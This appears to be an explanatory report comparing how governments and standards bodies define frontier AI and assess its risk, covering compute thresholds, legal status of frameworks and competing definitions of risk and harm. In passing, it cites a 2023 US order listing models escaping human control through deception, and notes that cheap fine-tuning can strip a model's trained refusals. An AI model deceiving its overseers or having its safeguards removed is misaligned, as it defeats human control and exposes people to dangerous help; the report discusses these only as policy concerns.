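# How governments and standards bodies assess risk from frontier AI, and why their terms and methods differ

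## The authorities, their documents and the steps of a risk assessment

"Frontier AI" is the usual policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and standards organisations have published many frameworks for assessing the risk from these models. Here, a framework means any official or company document on how to identify, estimate or judge that risk. Some are laws that carry fines. Others are guidance that a company may ignore, and a few carry a notice that they do not represent the policy of the government that published them.

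Developers release the same model in many countries, so more than one authority may assess it, which raises the question of whether their results can be compared. The British and American government institutes for AI testing gave an early, partial answer in November 2024, when they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests, and together they reported what the model could do in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. They did not estimate how likely the model was to cause harm, or how much harm, so a regulator deciding whether the risk was acceptable would have had to estimate both separately.

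### Who publishes what, and with what force

Most of the federal documents in the United States are voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes measurement guidance and has no power to fine AI companies. Its central document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is a guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector. It divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 act, before ChatGPT existed, and it covers AI in general. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, dates the release to 26 January 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI to 26 July 2024. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation,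 to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so a comparison of American and European lists of harms can depend on which edition is used.

Binding duties on frontier developers have come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. At the federal level, President Trump chose a voluntary pact, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) dates to a meeting with company heads in late September. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's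 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The main British documents are research papers and test reports, neither of which binds developers. *Frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It covers misuse, social harms and loss of control, and its outside reviewers included the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. DSIT states on the paper's page that it "does not represent government policy", though people often quote it as the British position on AI risk. It is much better evidence of what British officials and their advisers were reading and thinking in October 2023 than of what the government had decided.

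The European Union has the strongest legal instrument, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the EU's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) to assess and mitigate that risk. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this duty, and fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The Act leaves the method largely open, but a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it has more influence than ordinary guidance because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

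China also has both rules and guidance. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in China. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework as guidance in September 2024 and a second version a year later, both under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Readers abroad sometimes confuse this framework with one from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI Safety Governance Framework among regional efforts and the Shanghai framework among independent proposals.

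Standards bodies write for organisations of every kind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and it often works with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), sets out a general process for managing any type of risk. ISO confirmed that edition in 2023 and does not allow its use for certification. A third edition, now a committee draft, will replace it. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the AI standards mostly address narrow systems, built for one task, because committees largely developed the standards before general-purpose models arrived.

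The summits were supposed to give these authorities common ground. At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They also recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, so each kept the right to assess and regulate the risks separately.

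The scientific half of that promise led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and whose second edition came out in February 2026. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their testing institutes in a network, and a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the final statement. The next summit was held in New Delhi a year later.

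The table lists the main documents. An asterisk marks those whose publishers state that they do not represent government policy or governments' views.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Addressee | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | February 2018 | ISO | Any organisation | Voluntary standard, not certifiable |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | NIST | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary, under revision |
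| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | ISO and IEC | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary standard |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 (in force) | Chinese regulators | Providers of public services in China | Binding |
| *Frontier AI* discussion paper* | October 2023 | DSIT | Summit participants | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | The signatories, and developers | Political declaration |
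| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Companies, with the British and South Korean governments | The signatory companies | Voluntary |
| Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | NIST | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Voluntary |
| AI Act | August 2024 (in force) | European Union | Providers and users of AI in the EU | Binding, with fines |
| Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act |
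| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | TC260, China | Developers, providers and users of AI | Guidance |
| Transparency in Frontier AI Act | September 2025 | State of California | Frontier developers | Binding, with fines |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition* | February 2026 | Expert group under Bengio | Policymakers | None |

### The institutes and their names

Government institutes do much of the testing, and their names have changed often enough to confuse people searching the literature. The British one began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Observers took the latest name as a sign that it would not address questions such as algorithmic bias and free speech.

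The US AI Safety Institute started in November 2023 inside NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since October 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The latest name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, so a recent American document on "SI risk" may well be about ordinary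 chatbots. NIST had retitled its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed there still has its old title.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's tasks, which shape what it measures. The center conducts unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and assesses the systems of American adversaries. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task is in tension with any effort to align American and European assessments.

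Outsiders can compare the center's findings with anyone else's only if they can read them. An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Two former government officials told the reporter that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money.

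The halt does not seem to extend to guidance on method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. The network of institutes has also been working on method. It dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI. Shared practices would help two institutes run the same test in the same way, but their conclusions about risk would still depend on the other steps of an assessment.

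### The steps in ISO 31000

ISO 31000 comes closest to a shared description of those steps. To see how they fit together, suppose a primary school wants to take thirty pupils swimming at a lake. All figures in this example are invented.

The first step in the standard is "scope, context and criteria", which Ziosi and colleagues shorten to "planning". The school sets the scope as one afternoon at this lake with thirty ten-year-olds. It considers the context, such as the number of teachers, the lifeguard on duty and the school's legal duty of care. It also sets the risk criteria it will use to judge the result: the trip will go ahead only if the chance that a child drowns on it is below 1 in 100,000. ISO wants the criteria set at the start, with room to amend them later, because a school that estimates the risk first could then choose a limit that allows the trip.

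The next step is identification, in which the school lists what could go wrong without yet asking how likely it is. The lake bed drops away steeply ten metres from the shore (a hazard), and a child who swims poorly could step over the edge (an event) and drown (a consequence). The lifeguard is an existing control. Sunburn and wasps also go on the list. ISO tells organisations to include risks whose sources they do not control, so the school must include the weather too.

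In the analysis step, the school estimates likelihood and severity. Children make 20,000 visits to the lake a year, and over ten years lifeguards have pulled two children out at the drop. That is 2 rescues in 200,000 visits, or 1 in 100,000. The school guesses that one such accident in ten would be fatal, which gives 1 death per million visits. For thirty pupils, the chance of a death is thirty times that, or about 1 in 33,000. This estimate rests on two rescues and a guess, and analysts of rare disasters usually have as little evidence or less. ISO says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, recommends combining techniques for those with severe consequences, and accepts results in words, numbers or both.

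Risk evaluation compares that estimate with the criteria. Here the estimated risk of 1 in 33,000 exceeds the limit of 1 in 100,000, so the trip as planned does not meet the criteria. The term is confusing in AI policy, where an "evaluation" usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A model evaluation supplies evidence for the analysis step, and a developer can run hundreds of them without carrying out a risk evaluation. When a risk does not meet the criteria, ISO lists several possible responses, including further analysis and reconsidering the objectives.

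The school chooses treatment. It ropes off the shallow water and estimates that this removes four fifths of the danger. The residual risk, what remains after the safeguard, is then about 1 in 167,000, and the trip can go ahead. For ISO, treatment also includes avoiding the risk by cancelling, sharing it through insurance, keeping it by informed decision, or even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Insurance therefore counts even though it doesn't make the children safer. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" more narrowly, for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm.

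In ISO 31000, "risk assessment" covers only identification, analysis and evaluation. Planning comes before it and treatment after, while consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout. An organisation may repeat the whole process several times. NIST's four functions divide similar work differently. "Map" covers context and identification, "measure" is mostly analysis, "manage" includes both the decision and the treatment, and "govern" applies throughout.

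The district council, which owns the lake, also assesses the risk. It uses the same records and the same guess about deaths, but it counts by the year. At a risk of 1 in a million per visit, 20,000 visits a year come to 0.02 deaths a year, or one in fifty years. The council's limit is one death in twenty years, so it accepts the risk and puts up no rope. The school and the council have reached opposite decisions about the same lake, and neither has made a mistake. ISO tells each organisation to base its criteria on its own values, objectives and resources. According to the standard, a structured approach gives "consistent and comparable results", but the next principle is that each organisation should customise the process.

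These two results can still be converted into one another, because both bodies give a rate and know the number of visits. If the council had written "unlikely, severe, amber", the school could not have worked out a number from it. If the council had measured only the depth of the water beyond the drop, the school could have used that in its analysis but would have had no estimate of the chance of drowning. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was likewise a measurement that could inform a risk analysis but did not estimate the risk.

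## What counts as frontier AI

AI authorities often differ in which models they cover. Some compare a model with its rivals, some count the computation used to train it, and some ask which dangerous tasks it can do. Others use a term broad enough to cover almost any chatbot. As a result, European law may require a provider to assess the risks of a model that falls below the threshold in California's law.

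### Comparison with other models

For the Bletchley summit, DSIT defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 that meant mainly large language models, although the department noted that later frontier systems might use other technology. The definition left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they cannot do as wide a range of tasks.

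The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed a week later, made nearly the same comparison but also included narrow AI that could cause harm and was comparably advanced. A specialised model for designing proteins could count as frontier AI under the Declaration but not under the paper that officials wrote to prepare for it. This matters for biological risk because some of the models that worry biosecurity specialists are trained on genetic sequences and cannot hold a conversation.

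The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it means October 2023, the bar stays at the level of GPT-4, which many models have since passed. If it means whenever someone reads the definition, only a handful of leading models qualify at any time. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul, drop the word and refer to "the most advanced models", which suggests that the bar moves over time.

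A relative definition, which covers the most advanced models at any given time, never goes out of date, and nobody has to predict how fast the technology will improve. But a model can drop out of the class without becoming any safer, just because a competitor released a better one. The definition also has to specify what "most advanced" means when one model leads in coding and another in biology. And a developer about to start training cannot know whether its model will be among the most advanced, so a relative definition is poorly suited to duties that apply before or during training.

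### Compute thresholds

Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento wanted a number that a developer could work out beforehand, and chose training compute. This is the count of arithmetic operations, roughly single additions and multiplications, that the chips perform while training a model. For a common type of language model, researchers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. It needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That puts it above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below California's, which is 10^26.

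The AI Act's top class, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The British paper uses much the same comparison. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its benchmark results, size, number of business users and other criteria.

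California's act has no such way of adding a model. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a safety framework, while smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model. The revenue test spares companies that could not easily afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with danger, since a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train the world's largest model without counting as a large frontier developer.

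Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the act has inspired New York's framework and a similar one in Illinois. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

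### Dangerous capabilities

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

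The order still needed a compute threshold to work. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was lower because small specialised models can be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's act kept the 10^26 threshold.

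Of these definitions, one based on dangerous capabilities comes closest to what people are worried about. But under such a definition, someone has to test whether a model can help to make a weapon before anyone knows if the law requires such tests. A model that passes may still have dangerous capabilities, since DSIT warned in 2023 that researchers and users frequently found abilities that testing before release had missed.

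The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses another term, "advanced AI", and concentrates on cybersecurity. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the order's provisions include classified benchmarking of AI models, but the summary is machine-written and AGORA's editors have not yet reviewed it. If officials used classified tests to decide which models a rule covers, a foreign regulator could not check whether its own list should include the same models.

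### General-purpose and generative AI

The International AI Safety Report mostly avoids having to decide which models count as frontier AI by writing about "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The broader term suits a review of scientific evidence, because a study of an ordinary chatbot can be informative about deepfakes or jobs. However, the report's findings about general-purpose AI may not hold for the smaller class of models that the EU regulates most strictly. The European Commission also uses the term in a narrower legal sense. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 100 times that amount of compute.

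China's Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, however capable the model is. They apply to a small company's public chatbot but not to a much stronger model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Chinese and European regulators could therefore each report that they had assessed every system under their rules, even if they had assessed hardly any of the same systems.

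### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

The broadest term is "Super Intelligence" (SI), though it sounds like the narrowest. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the September order that renamed AI in federal documents, defines SI as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", given objectives that people have set. The definition covers spam filters as well as GPT-6.

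"Super Intelligence" is a broad term. In a framework for bank examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, applies it to credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026). Banks have used statistical software for some of these jobs for decades.

The order applies to new documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless someone amends them, and that federal terms may now diverge from those in international standards and state laws. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November,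 to propose a statutory definition of SI. If Congress adopted one, it could change the scope of federal law as well as its terminology.

NIST replaced "AI systems" with "SI systems" in the abstract of its guide to attacks on AI systems, but left the rest almost unchanged. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) and the draft of the next edition, published under the same title on 9 November 2026 (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), have abstracts that differ only in that term, which appears three times, and in the name of the publication series. The draft's keywords still include "artificial intelligence" and do not mention SI. A keyword search will therefore find both editions, but a search of the abstracts for "AI systems" will find only the 2025 one. The draft has also moved from the series NIST AI 100-2 to a new one, SP 2400, so readers can no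 longer use its number to find the earlier edition.

Renaming terms makes real changes harder to notice. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes a focus on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems" and a new index of such attacks. "Agentic" refers to models that take long sequences of actions by themselves. The index is new material, but "SI" is only a new term for "AI". The guide's stated purpose, in its abstract, is "establishing a common language" for the field, yet one of its five authors works at the British AI Security Institute, whose own government still writes "AI".

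Agencies have even applied the term to events before the order. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended on 14 May, four and a half months before the president signed the order. The participants discussed cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, which are not specific to machines smarter than people.

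Usage is still mixed. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or was close to it. His meaning differs from both the order's and the one researchers use.

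### Two hard cases

A leading model trained with relatively little compute is a good test of these definitions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The table uses an invented figure of 6 × 10^25 operations for such a model.

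The other case is GPT-4, which was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR, a research group, rates models by the length of software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would take. GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks of 3 hours. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

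| Definition | Leading model of 2026 (6 × 10^25) | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT paper, 2023 | Covered | Covered only if "today's" means 2023 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Covered | No longer covered |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed covered | Presumed covered |
| California's act | Not covered | Not covered |
| US order of 2023, definition | Depends on dangerous capabilities | Depends on dangerous capabilities |
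| US order of 2023, reporting threshold | Not covered | Not covered |
| International AI Safety Report | Covered | Covered |
| US order of 2026, "Super Intelligence" | Covered | Covered |

California's result for the leading model is the most awkward in the table. The act is meant for frontier AI, but its duties to assess and report on models apply only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes this one. A large developer must still publish a safety framework if it has trained another model above that threshold. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended to leave out a model that advanced the frontier.

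A fixed compute threshold drifts relative to capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI measures this gain by comparing models' capabilities with the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It would fall below California's threshold at once and below the European one after roughly 15 months. The rate is an average with wide uncertainty, and developers also use more compute each year, so the training compute of leading models does not fall this fast. The threshold drifts whatever the exact rate, but legislators cannot know in advance how quickly.

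The European presumption errs in the other direction for GPT-4, by keeping an old model in a class that the law defines by the most advanced models. Its provider could try to rebut the presumption, but it isn't clear that the model should leave the class. GPT-4 can still do whatever harm it could do in 2023, even though an attacker would now have better tools.

The GPT-4 figure is also uncertain. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is also too high, by more than a factor of two, the model falls below the European threshold. Only the developer can easily measure a model's training compute, so regulators must rely mostly on the companies, or demand their records, to determine which models the law covers.

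### Fine-tuning after the original training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. DSIT pointed out that this can greatly improve a model's abilities in one field at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning adds little to the total number of training operations, so a law based on that total will barely reflect the improvement.

California adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The outcome is less clear if a different company does the second stage. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough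 compute on the model to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, neither company qualifies, so the frontier model has no frontier developer.

European law also counts training compute cumulatively, including the compute a provider uses to generate artificial training data. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. A modification that uses 10^23 operations, a third of one percent of the original, would fall far below this threshold, but it can be more than enough to remove the model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests. The original provider keeps its duties, but it may not know about the change if it has released the model for anyone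 to download.

The American order of 2023 also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. It therefore applied before anyone modified a model, but officials had to judge changes that nobody had made yet. Under a definition that compares models with each other, like the British one, a modified model would count as a new case. Whether it qualified would depend on what it could do, so someone would have to test it again.

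Compute thresholds don't catch improvements that involve no training. DSIT's examples include better prompts, tools such as web browsers, and "scaffolds", which are programs that let a model plan and carry out a long task step by step. A company can use a good scaffold to turn a chatbot into an autonomous agent without any more training.

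## What the word "risk" means in each framework

Two authorities can test the same model in the same way and still report different risks, because they mean different things by the word. The main split is between two definitions from standards bodies. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of objectives, while ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51 and written for people who draft safety standards, defines it in terms of harm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same harm-based definition from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which lists the law's definitions, repeats it almost word for word. The choice is consistent with the view of Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, that the Act is "product safety legislation at heart".

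NIST draws on both traditions. *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of its AI Risk Management Framework, cites ISO 31000 when discussing gains and a federal circular when discussing harm.

The British government has at least three definitions of risk. One is in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a paper for the Bletchley summit. Another is in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026), guidance for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. A third is in the lexicon of OPSS, the product-safety regulator.

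| Document | Definition of risk | What a risk is |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | An effect |
| Guide 51 and ISO 14971 | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | A quantity or rating |
| EU AI Act | As in Guide 51, but with "an occurrence" for "occurrence" | A quantity or rating |
| NIST framework | A "composite measure" of an event's probability and "the magnitude or degree of the consequences" | A quantity or rating |
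| Annex B | "A situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts" | A situation |
| UK government toolkit | "a potential future event that affects your objectives and impacts the outcomes" | An event |
| OPSS lexicon | A function of a hazard's level and "the likelihood (or probability) that the hazard will cause harm" | A quantity or rating |

The difference in the last column affects which statements about risk make sense. "The model doubled the risk" makes sense if a risk is a quantity, while "we found twelve risks" treats a risk as an event. Annex B forecasts that some risks will "increase in likelihood", which also fits an event. Under Guide 51 the likelihood is already part of the risk, so "the likelihood of the risk" counts it twice. Hardly anyone uses the word consistently. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 survey takes Guide 51 as its main guide to content, yet it also refers to the likelihood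 of a risk occurring.

The consultancy Risk Doctor (2020) objects that ISO defines risk as an effect, which means that delays, overspending and accidents count as risks when they are the results of something uncertain happening. The objection seems fair, although a note to ISO's definition adds that people usually express risk in terms of sources, events, consequences and likelihood. One hospital may list "hackers break in" as a risk while another lists "cancelled operations", and anyone who merges the two lists will count one problem twice.

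### Hazard, harm, threat and impact

Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance each year of a break-in to its computer network. A developer then releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Hackers use it, which would raise the chance to 3% if the hospital did nothing. But the hospital uses the same model to patch its own flaws sooner, so the chance rises only to 2%. Faster patching also saves staff time worth about £60,000 in an average year, though the amount is uncertain. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help attackers exploit them.

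In Guide 51 a hazard is a "potential source of harm", such as an unpatched flaw in the hospital's software. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, in this case the break-in. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The break-in is not itself a harm, so its probability is not the probability of harm. To estimate the probability of harm, assessors using Guide 51 also consider people's exposure to the hazard and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

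Say that half of all break-ins reach systems that patients depend on. In one in five of those cases, staff can't switch to manual work in time and a patient suffers a serious injury. The yearly chance of such an injury is then

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 0.2%, compared with 0.1% before the model came out. Both probabilities have doubled, but someone who gives "the risk" as 2% has left out two steps and said nothing about severity.

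Read literally, Guide 51's definition of harm does not easily cover stolen medical records, because the theft injures nobody and breaks nothing. Article 3 of the AI Act does not define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" includes infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights, alongside death and damage to property. A European assessor therefore has a good reason to count the loss of privacy as a harm.

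"Threat" has two meanings. In Annex B, it means "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". The hackers pose a threat in that sense, but a faulty patch that crashes the network does not, even if it hurts the same patients. ISO pairs threats with opportunities, so the faulty patch is also a threat in ISO's sense. A complete list of threats to the hospital could therefore include accidents if risk managers wrote it, but not if security staff did.

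The meaning of "impact" also varies. NIST uses it for any consequence of an AI system, good or bad. The British toolkit uses it for a score of how bad a consequence would be, which other frameworks call severity.

Some American politicians and officials use "hazard" for a grade of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, would have NIST and other agencies set "hazard levels" for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would rate the model and come with its own safeguards, but it would not be an estimate of risk. Translation can also confuse hazard with risk. According to Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, the French word "risque" can also mean the source of harm, which in English is the hazard. A list of "risks" translated from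 French may therefore be a list of hazards.

### Whether gains count

ISO's definition of risk includes gains. Its notes define an effect as a deviation from the expected, which can be "positive, negative or both". The gain must be uncertain, so the hospital's uncertain saving of staff time counts as a risk, but a guaranteed saving would not.

Suppose a break-in would cost the hospital £4 million. Raising its annual probability by one percentage point adds £40,000 to the expected loss each year, and the expected saving is £60,000. The finance director can truthfully report under ISO 31000 that the model's effect on the budget is favourable by £20,000 a year. A safety engineer using Guide 51 will report, also truthfully, that the risk to patients has doubled. ISO 31000 doesn't call for subtracting the loss from the saving, but its definition of risk covers both, which makes the subtraction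 easy.

Definitions based on harm count the faster patching to the extent that it prevents harm, which is why the engineer starts from 2% and not 3%. They leave out the £60,000. An assessor who tested only how well the model helps attackers would arrive at 3% and overstate the chance of a break-in under any of these definitions.

The other frameworks are less clear. NIST includes positive consequences in its general definition, but says that "when considering the negative impact" risk depends on the size of the harm and its likelihood. An American assessor would probably report the doubled risk and list the saving separately as an opportunity. Annex B defines risk only by detrimental impacts. It mentions that AI will improve digital defences, but doesn't weigh that against the attacks. Yet its conclusions warn of a "risk" that public anxiety could keep people from the technology's benefits,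 which treats a missed gain as a kind of harm. The toolkit encourages departments to take "a good risk in pursuit of benefit", and an event that "affects your objectives" could well be beneficial. But its impact scale runs from negligible to catastrophic, so the hospital has nowhere to enter the saving.

Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because they see the main objective as protecting human life and physical integrity. Another reason to prefer it is that the people who gain are often not the people who get hurt, as when the hospital keeps the £60,000 and a patient suffers the injury. But withholding a model also has disadvantages, and an assessor who records only harm will miss some of them. It seems best to estimate gains and harms separately, because a minister can subtract one from the other later but cannot recover the two figures from a net result.

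### Whose objectives and whose harm

ISO wrote its guidelines for managing risk "faced by organizations", and the objectives in its definition are the organisation's own. If a model's developer applies ISO 31000, an injury to a hospital patient matters to the extent that the developer has made public safety one of its objectives, or worries about lawsuits and its reputation. The standard allows a developer to make public safety an objective, and it counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder. But two developers could release equally dangerous models and report different risks because their objectives differ.

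The toolkit's phrase "your objectives" has the same limitation, although its readers are public bodies and one of its categories covers people's physical and mental well-being. Definitions based on harm start with who or what could be harmed. ISO/IEC's definition covers people, property and the environment. NIST's list is longer and ranges from individuals and communities to society and "the planet". Annex B covers civil society and the population but excludes military risks.

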